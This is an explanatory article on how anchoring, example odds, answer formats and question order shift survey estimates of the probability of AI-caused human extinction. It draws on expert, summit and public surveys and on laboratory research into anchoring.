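# Anchoring, example values and question order in surveys about AI catastrophe

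## How a survey question can move a stated probability

For more than a decade, researchers have asked forecasters, AI researchers, people who work on AI safety and members of the public to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. People use the answers to argue over how seriously to take the risk, but the answers depend partly on the question itself. Psychologists have long known that the details of elicitation, the procedure by which a survey or interviewer gets a person to state a probability, can shift the result. The best-known case is anchoring, in which a person sees or produces a number, the anchor, before answering, and the answer moves towards it.

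Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in AI safety and related fields, polled the people due to attend. The median among 59 of them was 25%.

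Much of that gap surely comes from who answered. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at leading AI venues. Most people at the summit had already decided to spend their careers on threats to humanity's survival, and the 59 are only those who agreed to have their answers made public. Even their answers varied widely, from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50% and a mean of 34%.

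But the two groups also answered different questions. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. The summit's organisers asked about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and named no cause, so the 25% is not strictly a figure for AI. One respondent attributed most of their probability to knock-on effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The deadline, by contrast, would tend to lower the figure, since it excludes anything later than 2100. Leaving out "severe" may have let in milder outcomes, and respondents read "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

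People's answers vary widely even when the wording is the same. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered one identical ESPAI question, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. More often, surveys differ in several ways at once. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the same question for the audience of a talk at Harvard University, where Soares was about to argue that advanced AI threatens everyone's survival. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 people fell in the 40–60% range, the middle of which is 45 points above the ESPAI's 5%. The audience had chosen to come, differed from the ESPAI's researchers in other ways, and answered more than two years later. Kestin and Soares had also told people to assume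 that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and had them choose from a list of ranges instead of filling in a blank. They do not attribute the difference to any single cause, and nobody can say how much each one contributed.

### Five routes from question to answer

Example values are sample probabilities that a surveyor shows with the question, such as the odds of being killed by lightning. They can help people who rarely handle small numbers. But respondents who have just read about chances of one in several hundred thousand may give lower probabilities than those who have just read about coin flips.

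The answer menu is the fixed list of values or ranges from which a respondent must choose, whereas an open answer lets them write any number. The menu at Harvard had seven ranges, with a single range for everything under 5% and 40–60% in the middle. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has to tick the same box as someone who puts it at 4%, and anyone who picks the middle range because it seems moderate gives a probability of about 50%.

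Other people's forecasts and a respondent's own earlier answers can both act as anchors. When Kestin and Soares repeated their question about an hour later, 61% of the audience chose the same range as before. Either settled belief or a wish to look consistent could explain that result. Respondents may also have seen published forecasts long before a survey begins. Kauk put the ESPAI question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%, and found that 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk therefore doubts that the models were judging independently. It is unknown how many human respondents have a published median in mind when they answer.

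Earlier questions can change the answer to a later one even when they contain no numbers, which is known as a question-order effect. The answer may move towards what the earlier question brought to mind (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). People who have just rated a list of harms from AI might give extinction a higher probability because the list made them gloomy, or a lower one because extinction seems far-fetched beside deepfakes and lost jobs. Reading material could have a similar effect. After the summit poll came out, one critic pointed out that the organisers' reading list had included memos urging more attention to AI-enabled takeovers by humans, a cause that respondents ranked highly for extra resources. An organiser, who did not have full data, replied that some people had answered after reading the memos but that many had probably answered before.

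A described scenario is an account of how a catastrophe might unfold, which respondents read before giving a probability. Detail can make an outcome easier to believe, even though each added detail makes that exact story less probable. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, argues that if a briefly shown number can move a judgement, a whole film such as *The Terminator* might move it further. He is extrapolating from laboratory results, not reporting a finding about films.

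### Informing, hinting and pulling

An example number in a survey question can change a respondent's answer with or without giving them a good reason to change it. Suppose a surveyor mentions that a person's lifetime chance of dying by lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Someone who had been using "1%" to mean "almost never" may learn from this that a probability can be far below 1%, and correct an answer that had misstated their own view. Respondents may also take the figure as a hint about what the surveyor thinks is normal, if they suppose that the examples are about the size of the expected answer and that 20% would look odd beside them. Or they may move their answers closer to the number without having gained any reason to do so.

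Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of anchoring. In the classic demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Yudkowsky recounts, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants who believed the wheel was random had no reason to treat the number as a hint, but their estimates still moved towards it. Surveys about AI can't isolate anchoring as well, because their designers choose the examples deliberately and respondents can reasonably assume that they do.

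How to interpret a shift depends on which of these happened. If the lightning figure informed people, the answers given with it are better, and surveyors should always include it. If it hinted at an answer, people were partly guessing what the surveyor had in mind. If it only pulled answers towards itself, there is no reason to prefer the answers given with it, except that those given without it may have been pulled by something else. Asking for a percentage, for instance, may draw people towards the range from 1 to 99.

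A commenter made that last suggestion beneath *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post in which the Forecasting Research Institute released the results of a 2022 tournament. The same commenter observed that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels like a low estimate while 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one, though they are the same number. On this account, some people believe that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and the format of the question can greatly change the number they give without changing that belief. The idea is plausible, but the commenter offered it as an intuition, without data.

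### What random assignment can settle

To find out how much the wording alone changed an answer, a surveyor has to randomly assign respondents to different versions of the question. Random assignment spreads optimists, worriers and well-read people roughly evenly across the groups, so any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the version. Grace and colleagues did this with questions about timing. Half of their respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and half gave years for fixed probabilities. The group with fixed years put a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 34 years away, while the group with fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Comparing the ESPAI with the summit poll could not support such a firm conclusion about wording.

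The simpler substitutes are all inconclusive. Asking respondents whether a number influenced them does not work because, as Yudkowsky notes, people typically deny an influence that the experiment has just measured. Asking the same people twice avoids comparing different groups, but other things change in between. At Harvard, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range after the talk, and Kestin and Soares concede that some of the audience may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. They had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk.

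A surveyor can also show respondents two wordings together, as Rob Bensinger did in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* in case they drew very different answers. However, respondents who see both versions can reconcile their answers, which hides the effect that separate groups would reveal. Bensinger's wordings also differed in substance. Someone who thought misalignment would remain dangerous even after an enormous research effort could consistently give a lower probability to the question about too little technical safety research than to the one about misaligned AI in general. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because groups ought to answer differently when their questions mean different things. Only a careful reading of the questions can distinguish a legitimate difference from a distortion. An experiment that changes two features at once also can't show which one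 caused a difference in answers.

An experiment can show that two versions of a question produce different answers, but not which answer is closer to the truth. A weather service can check whether rain fell on about 30% of the days to which it gave a 30% chance, but nobody can do this for human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the public about human extinction by 2100 using two versions of a question, and obtained medians of 5% and 1 in 15 million. Nobody would be left to check these figures after an extinction, and survival to 2100 would favour the lower one by a ratio of only about 1.05 to 1, because survival is 95% likely under the higher figure and almost certain under the lower.

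Short-range forecasts have so far offered no way round this, because people who predict the near future well do not lean towards one view of the distant future. The tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports known outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions and finds no correlation between accuracy on those and beliefs about existential risk. The next wave of questions resolves in 2030. Even a strong correlation would mainly have shown whose forecasts to trust, and only indirectly which wording to trust.

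Grace and colleagues infer that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question produce large changes in the answers, then even the pooled answer to any one version is doubtful. This lowers confidence in both the high and the low figures.

### Measuring a shift in log-odds

Comparing such effects requires a scale that works for small probabilities as well as large ones, and percentage points work poorly for small ones. A fall from 5% cannot exceed 5 points, so a drop to 1 in 15 million (almost exactly 5 points) looks barely larger than a drop to 1 in 1,000 (4.9 points), and no larger than a rise from 5% to 10%.

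Log-odds avoid the problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 5% has odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of −2.94. A probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.20, so moving from 5% to 10% is a shift of about 0.75. A probability of 1 in 15 million has log-odds of −16.52, so moving there from 5% is a shift of about 13.6.

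| Change in the stated probability | Size in percentage points | Size in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 0.20 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 5% to 25% | 20 | 1.85 |
| 5% to 1 in 1,000 | 4.9 | 3.96 |
| 5% to 1 in 15 million | 5.0 | 13.6 |

The gap between the ESPAI median and the summit median is 1.85, even though the two surveys asked different people differently worded questions. The gap between the public's answers to the two versions of its question is more than seven times as large.

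An answer of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, and some AI researchers gave that answer, so anyone averaging log-odds must first decide how to handle the zeros. Medians above zero don't have this problem. Percentage points are also a better guide for some decisions. A government weighing expected deaths will care much more about the difference between a risk of 5% and 1 in 1,000 than about the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 15 million.

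Log-odds also show how much evidence a shift would require. Going from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the odds, which would be reasonable after learning something twice as likely to be true if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Going from 5% to 1 in 15 million divides the odds by nearly 790,000, and no list of everyday odds contains evidence that strong about human extinction. If such a list informs people at all, it must do so by showing them how to express an existing belief as a probability. Any part of the shift that this does not explain is hint or pull.

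## Laboratory experiments on anchoring

The best evidence that a number can shift an estimate comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign the numbers and ask questions with known answers. These experiments show how strong the effect can be, which kinds of number produce it and whether anything protects people from it.

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, reported an experiment in which participants estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Spinning a wheel of fortune gave a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that received 10 and 45% in the group that received 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not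 reduce the effect.

The higher-or-lower question made everyone think about the number, which a passing mention in a survey may not do. The instructions also told people to start from the number, which may help explain why they stayed near it, but later experiments without that instruction still found the effect.

People can also produce an anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which is larger when the sequence starts with 8 × 7 × 6.

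To compare anchoring across different kinds of question, researchers need a common measure. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first put their questions to a calibration group, who saw no anchors. They then set the anchors for other participants at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the calibration group's answers, which made them fairly extreme but not absurd. Their anchoring index compares how far apart the answers are with how far apart the anchors are:

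anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the medians are as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

One of Jacowitz and Kahneman's own questions gives a higher value. They asked some people whether the Mississippi was longer or shorter than 70 miles and others whether it was longer or shorter than 2,000 miles. The median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles, so the index is 1,200/1,930, or about 0.62. The calibration group's median was 800 miles. Since the river is roughly 2,350 miles long, the high anchor made the typical answer more accurate. The index measures how strongly anchors move answers but does not measure whether the answers become less accurate.

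### Why estimates move

Psychologists have proposed several explanations of anchoring, and they make different predictions about which numbers should matter.

The oldest explanation of anchoring is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich developed this into a step-by-step model. A person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer, moves away from it if not, checks again, and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Plausible values form a range, so people who start outside it stop near the end closest to the anchor. Epley and Gilovich first applied the model to anchors that people supply themselves. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka, for instance, may start from 0°C and work downwards.

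If people start from the anchor and adjust too little, those in a hurry should end up closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested that prediction in four preregistered experiments with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a certain figure. The average estimate was about 1,570 km higher with high figures than with low ones, but a time limit did not significantly strengthen the effect. People with the limit finished in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried, so this experiment alone would be weak evidence. The other three also found no effect of time, including one that gave some participants only seven seconds per answer. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the model, but they still think some adjustment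 model is the most promising approach.

The adjustment account also does not easily explain the effect of plausible anchors, since a person who finds an anchor plausible has no reason to adjust in either direction. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed a different mechanism for these cases, which they called selective accessibility. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, a person may picture it running the length of the United States. Someone asked about 200 miles need only think of Louisiana. The facts that come to mind during the comparison tend to fit the anchor, and they are then easier to recall when the person makes an estimate.

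On this account, the recalled facts should matter only if they are relevant to the second question. Strack and Mussweiler had 32 students in Germany compare one dimension of a landmark with a high or low number. For example, some judged whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres. All the students then estimated either the same dimension or a different one, such as width. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension stayed the same, but by only 0.24 when it changed. If having a number in mind were enough to cause anchoring, changing the dimension should have made no difference. But the result is fragile because each condition had only about eight people, and Röseler and colleagues consider later experiments to have falsified the selective accessibility model.

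Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argue that an anchor changes how large other numbers seem. After thinking about 15 pounds, a person may feel that 1,000 pounds is a lot and choose a lower figure for the weight of a giraffe, even though their impression of the giraffe hasn't changed. If this is right, it shouldn't matter what the first number referred to. In one of their experiments, comparing a price with the cost of a GPS device shifted people's estimates for a camera about as much as comparing a price with the cost of the camera itself.

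This theory, known as scale distortion, also implies that a more recent number on the same scale should override an earlier one. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this on 512 people in Prague. For each of 13 objects, a device like a slot machine generated a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether the object's size in metres was larger or smaller than that number. They estimated the sizes only after making all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so twelve other questions separated each anchor from its estimate. Going from the lowest possible anchor to the highest still raised estimates by about 234 metres, nearly a quarter of the difference between the anchors. The number considered immediately before an estimate had little effect. Bahník concludes that scale distortion is not the main cause of ordinary anchoring, although it may contribute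 in some settings.

Finally, people may assume that the questioner chose the number for a reason. *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this view with a thought experiment. Aliens ask a captive whether their spaceship's drive is more or less than 40 million years old, and then ask for its exact age. A sensible captive who knows nothing about the drive would take the 40 million into account. If participants in experiments reason this way, they are learning from the question, and are misled only because experimenters deliberately choose numbers far from the truth. We would then expect people to ignore numbers they know are random, and the number to affect the answers of those who know the subject well less.

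The evidence on random numbers is mixed. In experiments on the prices people would pay or accept for goods, some researchers found a strong effect when participants used digits from their social security numbers as anchors. According to the same post, two later teams rolled dice in front of participants and found no effect. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies of such prices and found a moderate effect, which was larger when the anchor wasn't random. This fits the idea that people treat anchors as information. But Bahník's participants watched the slot machine spin and still moved towards its numbers. And when Chapman and Johnson asked participants in a 1999 experiment whether the anchor had been informative, about a third said it had, yet the correlation between anchor and answer was only a quarter as strong among them as among the rest. Treating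 anchors as information probably explains part of the effect in many experiments, but it can't explain all of it.

### How well the effect replicates

Anchoring has replicated well, at least when people must think about the anchor, although many other well-known findings in psychology have not. In the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*) repeated 13 classic and recent findings with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. To test anchoring, they asked participants to estimate the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.17 standard deviations on the distance, 2.42 on the births, and amounts between these on the other two questions. All four differences were statistically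 significant in the expected direction in every sample.

These effects look larger than the 0.93 that Klein and colleagues list for the original experiment, but the figures are not directly comparable. The original figure is an average correlation across 15 questions, whereas the new ones compare separate groups. According to the LessWrong post's analysis of the raw numbers, the anchors moved answers less in the replication than in the original on all four questions. This can happen even when the standardised effect grows, if the answers within each group are less spread out.

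Klein and colleagues also changed the procedure. Jacowitz and Kahneman had asked participants whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor, but Many Labs told them which it was. Someone who doesn't know the height of Everest learns something from being told that it is higher than 2,000 feet, or lower than 45,500. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore reflect a reasonable use of true information, which makes Many Labs strong evidence that explicit numbers influence estimates but weaker evidence that this influence is a mistake. The effect was largest for births, about which most people know little, and smallest for the distance between two famous cities, as one would expect if people rely on the anchor when they know little else about the quantity.

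*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in the journal *Management Science*, combines 2,601 effects from published and unpublished studies. The average difference between groups is 0.825 standard deviations. If answers followed a bell curve, about 80% of people in the low-anchor group would fall below the average of the high-anchor group. The estimate stays large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But nearly 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect in any particular case. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was random, described a different dimension from the one being estimated, or had merely been shown to people.

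Findings that merely seeing a number shifts people's estimates have a particularly poor replication record. In 2008, Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich asked 207 people to predict what share of a new phone's sales would be in the United States. The average answer was 58% among those told the phone was called the P97 and 52% among those told it was called the P17. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two failed attempts to repeat this work. In one, with 6,826 participants, the averages were 50% and 49%, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations compared with 0.30 in the original. The other, *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks and colleagues, 2020), reports three studies that found no significant effect of incidental numbers but a robust effect with the standard procedure. Shanks and colleagues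 suggest that anchoring occurs only when the situation requires people to think explicitly about the number.

By contrast, a commenter on the LessWrong post recalled a large anchoring effect at a forecasting workshop they had attended. About a dozen people estimated the probability of a future event. They could look things up on the internet and knew how to break a problem into parts. Afterwards the organisers revealed that half the sheets had a large number, perhaps 50, printed in the corner, and half a small one, perhaps 2. As the commenter remembered it, the average answer was about ten times as high in the group with the large number. The story is striking because it concerns a real forecast, but with so few people, one or two high answers could have produced the gap. The replications had thousands of participants and deserve far more weight.

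### Whether expertise, money or warnings help

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested whether anchoring also affects professionals. They asked estate agents, who make similar judgements every week, to value a house with an actual listing price of $74,900. As Strack and Mussweiler recount, the researchers used listing prices of $65,900, $71,900, $77,900 and $83,900, from 12% below the real one to 12% above it, and higher listing prices led to higher valuations. All four prices were plausible, so the agents had no obvious reason to reject any of them. They also had some reason to trust the figure, because sellers usually set asking prices with the market in mind. The agents' expertise did not stop them from relying on a misleading number, though they might have discounted one that they knew to be arbitrary.

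Research on courts has tested both relevant and irrelevant numbers. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter, describes trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average who were swayed by the sentence that someone else had demanded. A prosecutor's demand may contain a real opinion about the case, so here too a judge could defend giving it some weight. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack also studied numbers that had no bearing on the case, whose influence is harder to defend as learning. Röseler and colleagues cite their 2006 paper as evidence that random or uninformative starting points can bias judges' decisions.

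Knowledge seems to weaken anchoring somewhat. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the large meta-analysis, lists knowledge among the factors associated with a weaker effect. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a new experiment by the same researchers with 1,968 participants, in which people who felt they knew more about a question moved less towards the anchor. This finding is only a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel knowledgeable. Familiarity with a subject also does not always help. In *What have I just done?*, anchors influenced people's estimates of their own recent behaviour as much as their estimates of other people's.

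In the meta-analysis, anchoring was weaker in experiments that paid people for accuracy, but those experiments may have differed from the others in many ways. In the metastudy, which assigned these incentives at random, they had little or no effect, consistent with what Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974. Payment can make people try harder, but it doesn't give them information about which way to adjust their estimates or how far.

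Warnings have done no better. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) replicated three influential studies with 657 participants in total and found no evidence that telling people about anchoring beforehand reduced it. They also found no effect of cognitive load (an extra task that occupies a person's attention). The metastudy, which had about three times as many participants, did find that load strengthened anchoring, so the smaller replications may have missed a modest effect.

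A more specific remedy is to ask people to "consider the opposite" by listing reasons why the anchor might be wrong before they answer. If anchoring works by bringing supporting facts to mind, recalling contrary facts should weaken it. When Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tried this in 2000 with car experts valuing a used car, the effect shrank. The metastudy also found that debiasing reduced anchoring, so the remedy may be useful even though the theory behind it is now in doubt.

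Asking people why an anchor might be wrong would be harder to use in a survey about catastrophe. Someone who sees a low number and lists reasons why it is too low will probably give a higher answer, but nobody can check whether that answer is more accurate or has overshot. The car experts had a market price to aim for. A surveyor could ask for reasons on both sides, or randomly assign some respondents to each side to measure how much the request itself changes their answers.

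Surveyors can't easily identify the respondents most prone to anchoring and adjust for them. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that existing methods do not measure individual susceptibility reliably. Researchers can estimate how far an anchor shifted a group's answers, but they can't work out from one person's answer what that person would have said without it.

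### What carries over to catastrophe probabilities

In most of these experiments, participants estimated quantities with known answers, such as heights, lengths and populations. Few anchoring experiments have involved estimating probabilities below 1%, and none of those described above did. Researchers have also mostly studied how anchors affect single-number answers. Holm and colleagues (2023), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, a plan for a new experiment, note that the effect of anchors on people's whole range of uncertainty is largely unexplored. One person who gives a 5% chance of extinction may be fairly confident in that figure, while another may consider anything from 0.01% to 50% reasonable. There is little laboratory evidence on how an anchor would affect each of them.

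The size of the effect is difficult to extrapolate to very small probabilities because it depends on whether answers are measured in log-odds or percentage points. In log-odds, the wheel of fortune's anchors of 10% and 65% were 2.82 apart and the median answers were 0.90 apart, which gives an index of 0.32. If the same index applied to very small probabilities, anchors of 50% and 1 in 300,000 would put the medians about 4 apart, roughly the distance from 5% to 1 in 1,000. In percentage points, those anchors are 50 apart, and the original index of 0.36 would imply a gap of 18 points. The two calculations give very different forecasts for anyone who would otherwise have answered 5%, and the experiment cannot show which is right. Even the log-odds estimate is far below the gap of 13.6 between the public's medians on two versions of a question about human extinction, one of which included example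 odds.

Anchors should influence the general public more than specialists, though the results for agents and judges show that specialists are influenced too. Strack and Mussweiler point out that people who already know the answer do not need to estimate it. A woman who is asked whether she is older or younger than 40 will still give her true age afterwards. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, but some researchers have settled on a figure and repeated it many times, and they might retrieve it regardless of what a survey shows them. People who are considering the question for the first time have no such figure, and may also have little idea how to express a very small chance.

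The rival explanations also make different predictions about the effect of a number that describes a different event, such as a death by lightning. Selective accessibility predicts little effect, because facts about lightning have no bearing on AI. Scale distortion predicts a larger one, since a person who has just considered 1 in 300,000 may find 1% enormous. The inference account predicts an effect if respondents take the number as a guide to the expected answer, and the adjustment account predicts one only if they use it as a starting point. A published forecast of extinction is closer to an ordinary laboratory anchor, because it concerns the quantity being estimated and people have reason to think it informative.

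Anchoring effects can also last longer than a single survey. Bahník describes one earlier study in which comparing a quantity with an anchor still affected estimates a week later, and another in which anchors affected how people valued goods after eight weeks. Respondents who once considered whether a well-known forecast was too high or too low might still be influenced by it when they take a survey. If so, a control group shown no number would include people already anchored elsewhere, and the experiment would measure only the additional effect of the number in the questionnaire.

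People can also anchor on one part of a problem when they estimate the probability of the whole. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets. Most preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, over drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. But most also preferred the 50% bet to drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the probability of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and adjusting too little. By the same reasoning, people may overestimate the probability of an AI catastrophe if they think of it as a series of likely steps that must all happen, and underestimate it if they think it could happen in any of several unlikely ways, even if the survey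 contains no numbers.

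## Example odds that cut the public's estimate from 2% to 1 in 30 million

The largest reported effect of question design on extinction estimates comes from a survey of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), its 2022 contest for experts and superforecasters, to compare their forecasts with the public's. It recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked them to answer in percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%).

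The institute then asked the same sample a different question. Respondents read ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. Estimates for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years also fell sharply.

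| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage, no examples | Median as "1 in X", with examples | First median divided by second | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 | 13.6 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | 13.3 |

With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

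However, the ratio between the answers to the two questions hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, even though their estimates of the dangers fell sharply.

### The same people, asked twice

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the people who gave the tiny numbers were the same people who had earlier said 2% and 5%. That rules out the simplest explanation, that the first survey happened to reach more worried people. It also makes the shift more surprising, because people who remember their first answer are usually somewhat reluctant to change it.

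However, everyone gave a percentage before seeing the examples, and asking them again with a lesson on small probabilities may have suggested that their first answers were too high. The institute could have measured this effect by asking a random half of the sample the original question again. Some of those answers would have changed too, but surely not by a factor of several hundred thousand.

The ratio is also not necessarily the amount by which a typical person changed their mind. Suppose that 51 people out of 101 say 5% and the other 50 say 1 in 15 million. The median is 5%. If one person switches from the high answer to the low one, the median drops to 1 in 15 million, although the other 100 people have not changed their answers. The real answers were not so neatly divided, and Karger says that the public changed their beliefs a lot. But when answers are spread over many orders of magnitude,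 a median can change greatly even if only a modest number of people change their answers. Since the same people answered both versions, the median of their individual changes would be more informative.

### Two changes at once

Respondents to the second survey gave their answers as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage, and they saw ten examples, whereas those in the first survey saw none. The published medians are not enough to tell how much each change contributed to the lower estimate.

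Two people argued about this beneath the institute's announcement. One, titotal, the commenter who had suggested that percentages draw people towards the range from 1 to 99, expected a large drop even with very few examples. Their reason was that in everyday life people mostly hear odds used for remote chances, such as winning a lottery, and percentages for events that could easily go either way, such as elections.

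The arithmetic of the two formats gives titotal's argument some support. To express 1 in 15 million as a percentage, a respondent has to write 0.0000067%, which few people would do unprompted. In the "1 in X" format, they can just write a large round number, and each extra zero makes the probability ten times smaller. But if X has to be a whole number, respondents can't express a probability between 50% and 100%.

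Still, the difficulty of writing small percentages can't fully explain the first survey's estimates. Respondents who thought extinction extremely unlikely but did not want to write 0% could have written 1%, the next whole number, yet the median answers were 2% for AI and 5% for all causes.

The other commenter expected the examples to matter more than the format, because so many of them were very improbable, and offered a small bet on it. They proposed testing the two separately. One group would see percentages, including very small ones: 50% for the coin, 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for a newborn becoming president. Another group would see odds, but only for fairly ordinary events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Titotal agreed that the experiment would be interesting.

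The table shows how the proposed groups would fit with the two surveys that the institute ran.

| Format of the answer | No examples | Ordinary examples, down to 1 in 100 | Examples down to 1 in 10 million or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | First survey: median 5% | Not proposed | Proposed group |
| "1 in X" | Not proposed | Proposed group | Second survey: median 1 in 15 million |

The examples would matter more than the format if the group with tiny percentages gave the lower answers, and less if the group with ordinary odds did. But the test would only compare the two influences, without measuring the size of either. If both groups gave the same median, the format and the examples might be equally strong or equally weak. A surveyor who randomly assigned people to all six versions could measure each influence separately and find out whether they reinforce each other. For instance,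 tiny examples might have little effect on people who must answer in percentages if they find the numbers too awkward to write.

Some earlier psychology studies had much the same flaw as the public survey. They reported that people make fewer conjunction errors (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone) when a problem uses frequencies rather than probabilities. Neace, Michaud and colleagues, in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, point out that these studies had changed the reference class, the group of cases to which the numbers refer, along with the format. The researchers ran five experiments to separate the effects of the two changes.

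### Removing the smallest examples

To study the influence of the examples, the institute ran a further round with the smallest probabilities removed from the list, according to Karger. Several respondents then gave AI-caused extinction the lowest number that remained.

This is the best evidence so far on the dispute between the two commenters, and it favours the one who blamed the examples. According to Karger, the researchers changed the list of examples but kept the format, and some answers changed. The format may still matter, since respondents may need both a format that makes small numbers easy to write and an example that shows how small their answers can be.

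Karger does not say how many people "several" was or what the new median was. It would matter little if a few dozen respondents chose the last number on the list, but if more than half did, the surveyor in effect chose the median by deciding where the list should end.

The answers from people who did this are better understood as rankings than as probabilities. They ranked extinction by AI as no more likely than the least likely example on the page. An analyst could record such an answer as, say, "at most 1 in 300,000", which leaves open how far below that figure the person's belief lay. Karger is unsure how much to learn from these respondents, who might be badly miscalibrated or might only be trying to convey that the risk is very low.

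### What the low answers might mean

Karger raises the objection that people given a set of low numbers in the second survey will of course choose a low number. However, anchoring alone does not easily explain which number they chose. The examples ranged from a coin flip, at 1 in 2, to odds of 1 in 10 million. On a scale where each step multiplies the odds by the same amount, the midpoint is about 1 in 4,500, and the median answer was more than 3,000 times lower. At least half of respondents judged extinction less likely than a newborn becoming president, a comparison that involves some thought about extinction and not just exposure to numbers.

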